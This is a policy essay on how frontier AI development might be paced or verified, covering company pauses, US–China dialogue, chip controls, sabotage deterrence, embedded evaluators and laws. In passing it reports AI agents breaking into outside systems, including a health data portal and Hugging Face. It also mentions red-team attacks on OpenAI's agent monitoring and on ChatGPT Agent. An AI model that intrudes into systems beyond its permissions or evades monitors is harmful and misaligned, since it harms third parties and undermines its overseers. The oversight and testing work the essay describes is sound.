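Some evidence suggests that the training delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus of 26 October, which it had to file before selling shares, that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. False statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay. But this is evidence only that a delay occurred. A rival deciding whether to slow down would also need to know how long it lasted and what work continued in the meantime.

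Critics also say that the pauses involve little sacrifice. Anthropic launched new models on 9 November, two weeks after it had told investors about the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because index funds also had to buy the newly listed shares that day. However, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. If so, a six-week pause would give up as much of that progress as a 12-week pause would have then.

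Anthropic appears to have made a larger sacrifice by holding back Mythos for four months. Amodei, again giving his own estimate, said that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk" of its lead.

The charge that warnings about AI are good for business is harder to assess. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and published the essay 11 days later. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for the race to slow down. A leader gains if everybody slows equally, because the others lose their chance to catch up. It can also afford to comply with new rules more easily than a start-up can. The draft law that Anthropic was promoting in Washington in October would have given the government much narrower powers to stop a model than Amodei called for in November.

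A precaution can be useful even if a company takes it for commercial reasons, though it is reasonable to suspect such motives. If customers and investors reward caution, companies have a reason to be careful that does not depend on goodwill, which is how the race to the top is supposed to work. But investors can see an announcement much more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe, so companies may choose the precautions that attract the most attention. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

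Their behaviour since September gives some reason to agree with him. Anthropic released its next model ten days after Altman and Musk had endorsed pacing. In early November the leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were still releasing more advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The companies may still have made some sacrifice, since they might otherwise have moved even faster, but only they know what they would have done.

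## Frontier AI and rivalry between states

Amodei estimates that American AI companies that slowed down together could give up at most 6 to 12 months of progress before Chinese companies caught up. A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation, which only governments could negotiate. In late 2026 the American government was promising to stay ahead, the Chinese government was objecting to American attempts to hold China back, and other countries had little say.

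### What governments want

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States will keep its lead over China and everyone else. After President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). He claimed a lead of a year or more, while ChinaTalk estimated 6 to 7 months. A longer lead would leave more time for caution, but he did not suggest using any of it that way.

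Trump does not reject every rule. In November he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", as reported by Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. (His government calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, so that term appears in many official statements.)

The main domestic result so far is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. It may improve how each company supervises itself, but it gives them little protection against a rival that signs and then does not fully comply, and it does not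 bind Chinese companies.

China's government presents itself as the more cooperative power. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with Washington. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither statement commits China to limiting the AI it builds.

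Chinese commentators tend to connect American safety proposals with American efforts to stay ahead. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. A commentary from the state-run economic news site 中国经济网, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), welcomed the new dialogue but warned that technology barriers and zero-sum thinking would raise costs for both countries. American calls for pacing are open to the same suspicion. If both countries slowed equally while the chip restrictions stayed in place, China would remain second. Amodei, who made the best-known of these calls, has also campaigned for tighter restrictions.

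Countries that build no frontier models can still be harmed by them. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, an American government broadcaster. Many such countries have asked for a say in decisions about AI. In 2023 Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria were among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, even if nobody intended it. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI despite American objections. The panel can assess risks but has no power to stop anyone from creating them. Trump describes the United States and China as the only leading players, and the main talks on AI incidents involve only those two.

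### Chips and the value of a lead

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them. A single Dutch company makes the most advanced machines used in their manufacture. The United States and its allies can therefore restrict who gets enough compute to compete.

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It cited military uses, but the controls were a bid for advantage as well as a security precaution. Three weeks earlier the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible".

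Trump has loosened some export controls and tightened others. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was the best that China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting better chips in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that suppliers now need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China threatened countermeasures. These five countries are not part of the rivalry between the US and China, but they now need American permission to build some of their own data centres.

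The controls have had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for him and that money never had been. But the controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while they tried to build a domestic supply, and that they were probably many years behind. Trump acknowledged that China would develop its own chips if the United States refused to sell them.

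The best safety argument for seeking a lead is that a country that is ahead has time to stop and check its work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that democracies need a healthy lead partly so that they can use some of it to work on safety. Supporters add that it matters who wins, because an authoritarian government with far better AI than anyone else could dominate the world.

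The opposing argument is that each side's efforts make the other hurry. Suppose the United States would reach some dangerous level of capability in 24 months and China in 30, and that chip controls slow China by 20%.

| | United States arrives after | China arrives after | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 24 months | 30 months | 6 months |
| Controls slow China by 20% | 24 months | 37.5 months | 13.5 months |
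| Same controls, but rivalry makes both work 25% faster | 19.2 months | 30 months | 10.8 months |

In the last case, the controls lengthen the United States' lead but do not delay China. Both countries still have the technology after 30 months, and the United States has it alone for more of that time. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how much the real controls have slowed China or sped up anyone's development. Longer experience with advanced systems might help safety research, but only if the leader slows down, and Trump and Bessent talk about the lead as something to keep.

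Bessent gave another reason for staying ahead when he told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models", and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Defenders probably do need capable models, but his claim about the source of attacks is wrong, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations earlier in the year.

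Rendall and colleagues think racing for superintelligence is a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own security. At most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. Racing also makes war more likely, because it encourages governments to automate military decisions and makes the balance of power hard to judge. The winner might also lose control of what it had built. They note that other scholars expect espionage to wipe out any lead quickly.

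How persuasive this argument is depends mainly on the chance of losing control of the superintelligence. If the first one would reliably obey its owner, who owned it would matter enormously, and a government might reasonably accept some risk of war to avoid coming second, but being first would be worth very little if it would probably obey nobody.

### Is there a race?

In a 2025 RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe the pursuit of human-level AI by the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, but in their model restraint can be stable if a disaster would be severe enough.

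Others doubt that the two governments are playing this game. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that competition in AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race, because military spending on AI was a small part of defence budgets and most of the technology was civilian. He still worried that competition would tempt armed forces to use systems before they were safe. His point about budgets is weaker now that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and governments treat commercial AI as a source of national power. But most of that money is still private and meant to serve customers.

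In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that China's government was racing for superintelligence. He argued that American companies and officials were promoting the idea of a race, which could bring one about. This can happen even if no one lies, because a government that constantly hears that its rival is racing will be less willing to hold back, and its response will give the rival the same impression. The American arms build-up in response to an imaginary missile gap followed this pattern.

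The evidence on Chinese aims is mixed. A 2017 government plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI throughout the economy, and aims for more than 90% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2030. Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang has described human-level AI as DeepSeek's goal, and the head of Alibaba said in 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", which seems a fair reading of the government, but less so of the companies.

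The small number of H200 orders supports the same conclusion. A government desperate to be first would presumably buy every good chip it could, even if that hurt its own chip industry. But orders may also be low because Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad until November. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their best models, which helps a company that is behind win customers but would be a strange way to pursue a decisive advantage over everyone else.

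American aims are easier to document but almost as hard to interpret. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI. Trump's slogans describe AI development as a race with one winner. But in June his government restricted Anthropic's best model and delayed OpenAI's, so speed is not its only aim.

How each government uses scarce resources would be better evidence. The case that the two countries are racing would become much stronger if the Chinese government began to direct most of the country's best chips to one or two secret projects and leading Chinese companies stopped publishing their models' weights. It would weaken if the government kept spreading chips among many companies with ordinary products. A specific proposal for mutual, verifiable limits, of a kind Truman never made to Stalin, would test both governments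 more directly.

The value of winning is also uncertain. Some writers think superintelligence could let a country find its rival's missile submarines or build a perfect missile defence, either of which would remove the rival's ability to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would be hard to overcome even with superintelligence. If he is right, coming second would be survivable, in Jervis's sense, and a government could wait with less risk. But Rendall and colleagues point out that even a groundless fear of losing the ability to retaliate could make a government quicker to strike in a crisis.

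### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes to keep any country from winning a race to superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang ran a company that supplied AI training data when the paper was published, and now leads Meta's AI work.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a government would sabotage a rival's AI project before it reached superintelligence. The government would expect the rival either to control the system and dominate everyone else, or to lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either outcome would threaten the government's survival. If every government expects sabotage, none has much reason to make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI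 Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and says that something like it already exists. It opposes an American Manhattan Project for AI partly because the project would invite sabotage.

Sabotage could begin with spying and secret interference in a training run. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply, and finally to bombing. One proposal for keeping the standoff stable is for governments to make clear which actions they would respond to and how, and to build data centres far from cities.

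The threat works only if a rival detects the project in time, decides to attack and succeeds. If the chances of these are *d*, *c* and *w*, each given that the previous step has happened, the project survives with probability

1 − *d* × *c* × *w*.

If each is 80%, the project has about a 49% chance of surviving, which a government might accept for the sake of world dominance. Even if each is 95%, the chance is about 14%. These numbers are also invented. A successful attack might also only delay the project.

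Data centres are the easiest part to detect, because a large one uses as much electricity as a city and is visible to satellites. Satellite images cannot show whether its chips are serving customers or training a system meant to dominate the world, and a breakthrough in methods might need no new building. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often badly wrong. Supporters can reply that AI companies are large organisations that leak information, so spies would probably learn a good deal. But recursive self-improvement could shorten the time between a clear warning and a decisive lead. A government that knew this might attack on weak evidence, and a false alarm would then start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

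It is also doubtful that a government would carry out the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in a 2025 commentary for RAND, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while sabotage would mean striking first at a company that had not yet harmed anyone. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, although China could not have hit back with nuclear weapons. Governments have been more willing to attack weaker countries. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iraq responded with a larger secret programme, and Iran soon replaced its losses. Covert sabotage of AI therefore seems credible, but its effects might be temporary.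 Bombing would do more lasting damage, but few governments would risk it against a nuclear power.

The two sides might not be able to keep such a conflict small. A cyberattack on a data centre's power supply might also cut off a hospital, and the victim could not be sure that the attackers had stopped there. Rendall and colleagues warn that secret cyberattacks could lead a government to enter a confrontation unaware that its own systems were already compromised. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he keeps to that, any physical attack on their new data centres would be an attack on American soil.

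The best defence of the proposal is that a government frightened enough by a rival's AI may attempt sabotage whatever strategists recommend, and it is safer if both sides have thought about this beforehand. This is a good reason to discuss red lines and to keep data centres away from cities, but a much weaker reason to rely on sabotage to prevent a catastrophe.

### The US–China dialogue

The incidents of 2026 added the danger that an accident could look like an attack. If a test agent from one country broke into a power company in the other, officials there would have to decide quickly whether a government had ordered it. The two governments have agreed to set up a way to ask each other in such cases.

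In May, China announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The American government had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* was published. The two sides made firmer arrangements in September. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue as part of their existing trade talks, and had already held a first session.

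After Xi's visit, both governments published the results. The American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave the same terms but called the subject artificial intelligence. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference in name does little harm by itself, but governments that describe a one-page agreement differently may also disagree about what counts as an incident.

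Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what would justify using the AI alert channel between the two countries or how much each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

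Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's lower threshold would produce earlier warnings but also many more of them, and each warning would reveal something about the sender's models.

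Triolo also said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Even that might not be enough, because OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the target had been Chinese, even an honest American official could not have given any useful information during that time.

A communication channel also helps only if both sides are willing to use it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods, depending on how well it protected sensitive information. Technical staff who already knew one another might find it easier to keep talking than defence ministers do.

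On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, had already suggested that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

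It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own session in November, as no report of one has emerged and The Korea Times had taken the promised exchange to mean the Trump–Xi meeting itself. The two leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a friendly meeting that left the disputes over AI chips unresolved. Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to some "joint guardrails".

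The only specific result came from Bessent, who said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This would go further than a statement of November 2024, in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the meeting quoted Xi only on the general need for human control, and the terms "major" and "involved" are vague. For example, an officer who approves a list of targets chosen by a computer would count as involved. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored.

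## Which nuclear and biological controls could work for frontier AI

For now, the understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI relies on trust, much like the Biological Weapons Convention. Nuclear inspectors could check compliance because they had a scarce material to count. Frontier AI shares some of the features that made nuclear inspection possible and some that made biology hard to inspect.

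| | Nuclear weapons | Biotechnology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Almost none | Many advanced chips to train a model, far fewer to run a copy |
| Visibility of development | Large plants that leave traces | Low | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| Capable actors | Nine states | Perhaps thousands of laboratories, depending on the experiment | Roughly ten companies, and many more people once weights are public |
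| Private ownership | Weapons belong to states | Mixed | Almost entirely private |
| Speed of change | Decades | Years | Months |
| Reversibility | States can dismantle bombs | Nobody can recall a spreading pathogen | Developers can withdraw a closed model but not published weights |
| Agreement on the danger | Wide | Wide on weapons, disputed on research | Disputed |

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips from a very concentrated industry, which makes AI resemble nuclear weapons more than biology. Once the model exists, though, anyone who gets the weights can copy them. Trager draws this distinction for autonomous weapons, whose software spreads easily even though the hardware for a swarm remains hard to build. AI activity is also only partly visible from outside, since no satellite could have shown that agents inside a data centre were attacking Hugging Face.

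The count of ten companies is a rough judgement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and xAI and the leading Chinese developers make up most of the rest. Because these companies are private, inspectors would have to protect trade secrets as well as state secrets.

Treaties can take much longer to enter into force than AI companies take to release new models. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in February 2026, estimated that new models used to come every six to nine months, then every three to four, and might soon come every one or two. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force after thirty years.

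People agree less about the danger of AI than about that of nuclear war. The US government did not doubt what a hydrogen bomb would do. But according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" two days after Amodei urged companies to slow down.

### The general-purpose objection

In the AI Snake Oil essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of most nuclear comparisons. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, expect its largest economic effects to take decades, and argue that drastic measures meant for superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They would rather make society more resilient to whatever goes wrong.

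The objection is right that restricting AI training would deprive people of more than banning the production of weapons-grade uranium does. The uranium has few peaceful uses, whereas a training run that produces a model skilled at hacking may also make it a useful programming assistant. Inspectors would therefore have to judge a training run by its size, what the resulting model could do, or how carefully the company handled it, rather than by its purpose.

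Governments inspect nuclear reactors without inspecting everything people do with electricity. Controls on a few companies' largest AI projects would similarly leave most uses of AI alone. A model could help somebody make a dangerous virus long before AI transforms the economy, so slow economic change would not show that controls are unnecessary. The comparison with reactors is misleading for controls that have to reach ordinary users, which could include a limit on compute.

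### Counting chips

The size of a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they work. An inspector who knows the number and speed of the chips at a site can therefore calculate the largest run the site could finish in a given time.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. Reaching the threshold in 100 days would take about 29,000 of these chips and 40 megawatts of power, which would be hard to hide.

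AI chips are harder to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they can be reused after a training run, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium. If a country with a million AI chips concealed 3% of them, it could complete a forbidden training run every 100 days.

Current checks on AI are far weaker than nuclear safeguards. The United States licenses chip exports, and European law requires developers to notify the Commission when the computation used to train a model reaches 10^25 operations, but developers calculate that figure themselves. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped to supply restricted chips to China. If they are true, a major Nvidia customer evaded the export controls, the most closely watched part of the system. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Amodei supports,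 would require location verification for exported chips. This would help to find smuggled chips but would not show what they were being used for.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check compliance with rules on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the record matched the snapshots. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. They think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but many of the devices do not exist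 yet or have never been tested against someone determined to cheat.

Better algorithms create a different problem by letting developers reach the same capability with less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, or a halving every 6 months. The table applies each figure to the run that needs 29,000 chips today.

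| Time for the compute needed to halve | Chips needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 16 months | About 6,100 |
| 14 months | About 4,900 |
| 8 months | About 1,300 |
| 6 months | About 450 |
| 5 months | About 200 |

Governments could easily monitor sites with 6,000 chips, but 200 would fit in an ordinary company's server room. The number of chips needed may fall more slowly for small developers, since Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of the measured efficiency gains appear only at large scale. It may fall faster if AI takes over more of the research. Either way, officials would have to keep lowering the limit, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires a joint resolution of Congress for each new definition.

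Anthropic expects compute thresholds to become less useful over time. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company wants the law to replace them with capability thresholds. Capability thresholds would stay useful for longer, but measuring capability requires access to the model, whereas outsiders can estimate compute from a data centre's building and power supply.

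A government that had hidden chips before an agreement began would be the most dangerous violator. Foreign intelligence agencies might detect the chips through purchases, electricity use or defectors. Today, if a company broke a rule while using chips it had declared, probably only its own staff would know.

### A pause agreed by companies

In 1974, biologists voluntarily paused recombinant DNA research without the kind of equipment tracking that counting AI chips would involve. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how AI developers might do something similar. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a test found any, the model's developer would pause certain work, and the other developers would be told so that they could pause related work too. They would all then study the problem and resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions.

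Rival companies have cooperated on a small scale. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results, according to OpenAI. Neither company had to slow its own development to do this.

A joint pause would be legally riskier. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a promise among the leading companies not to train better models could look like such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court ruled against it. According to The Indian Express, Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could grant an exemption. The Defense Production Act also gives companies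 a defence against antitrust claims for acting under a government-approved voluntary agreement, though nobody has tested it on a pause in AI.

A stock market listing is a smaller obstacle to delay. American courts usually leave such decisions to directors, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against its stated purpose. Disclosure rules can help a little by giving rivals some evidence of a delay, as Anthropic's prospectus did.

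Commercial incentives would make a pause in AI research harder to sustain than the biologists' moratorium of 1974. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, and gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The biologists also had less reason to cheat, because a secret experiment did little for a scientist's career until it was published, whereas an AI company can profit from a secret model by using it to build the next one. Any developer that stayed out of the pause, in China or the United States, could keep training, and one that joined could cheat until an employee spoke up.

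### Outsiders inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's and report on whether it does what it claims. Amodei promised them on 12 September 2026, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, which it pays directly and already runs a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. On 15 October Anthropic gave the non-profit METR much better terms. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out what each may do.

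| Evaluator | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal tools | Anthropic can remove narrow categories, such as customer data |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
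| METR at OpenAI | Records and checkpoints from the largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, with a broader study of monitoring not yet settled |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models and alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

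Anthropic has largely kept its promise, at least on paper. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without the company's approval and say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI has not kept its promise, since its assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Thezvi's more serious complaint is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, although such checks were the main point of the idea.

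Outside reviewers have found problems when AI companies gave them access. According to METR, one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and discovered several new weaknesses. METR has also been willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In May 2026 it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and said it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR (2026)).

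Outside reviewers' limited capacity is a problem even by the standard Anthropic uses. The company compares METR's staff with the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but those examiners work in bigger teams and have legal powers. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," one security specialist said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

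An embedded team might notice a company cheating, particularly if worried employees could talk to the team freely. The team could publish what it found but could not stop a training run, and the company could decline to renew the arrangement. IAEA inspectors faced a similar limit in North Korea, where they detected a violation that other governments failed to end.

### A standards body and a waiting period

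In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more formal arrangement in which an American standards body would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers, is funded by them and is overseen by a federal agency. The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* reports that companies would take part voluntarily at first, but that a model might later have to pass the tests before its developer could deploy it in the United States. This rule would also cover open-weight and foreign models. The body could also coordinate a slowdown, which might ease the antitrust problem if Congress gave it the power to do so.

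Altman and Musk welcomed the plan, but nobody has adopted it. Government testing so far rests on voluntary agreements, though even voluntary testing has some value. In one such test, American officials combined two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with another kind of attack and broke in about half the time (OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025)).

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* argues that foreign companies probably would not submit to an American body, since their only incentive would be access to the American market. If a Chinese developer published its weights elsewhere, its non-compliance would be obvious, but the body could do little about it. Testing before release would also come too late to catch an accident during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

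Amodei wants Congress to require a 60 to 90 day wait, which would address development directly. It would apply only to much more capable models and exempt safety work. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares it to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The only version that exists is Anthropic's own 14-day wait, and Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

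Such a rule would be easier to check than a promise to "be careful", because computer logs record which model did which work. It would still need a good definition, because a developer could train a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as much more capable than the last, or label ordinary research as safety work. Embedded evaluators with access to the logs would have a fair chance of noticing either tactic, but people outside the company would have almost none.

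The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that large companies would end up writing the rules. Both are real dangers. To limit officials' power, Amodei says regulators should have to follow clear procedures before blocking a model, according to Mynavi News. A right of appeal to the courts would also help. It is harder to keep large companies from writing the rules when they have most of the expertise.

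### Laws and draft treaties

Most of the laws that could force a company to accept these checks are still proposals.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest power or rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Withdraw or recall a model, or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover (or €15 million, if higher) |
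| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee | Suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Draft superintelligence treaty (Scher and colleagues, 2025) | No government has adopted it | Ban training above 10^24 operations |

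The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, test its models and impose the penalties above. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it exempts military systems and research before release. A company that used its best model only to build the next one might largely escape the Act, and this case worries Amodei most. California requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks, including from internal use, but it does not make them hire an independent auditor.

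Fines may be too small to deter anyone in a close race. A hypothetical company with $50 billion in revenue could gain $1 billion by breaking a rule, with a 50% chance of detection. The European maximum fine of $1.5 billion would make the expected penalty $750 million, so breaking the rule would still be profitable. Under Californian law, the expected penalty would be at most $500,000. Losing access to the European market would hurt the company much more, and so might litigation. In November, California sued OpenAI over what it described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

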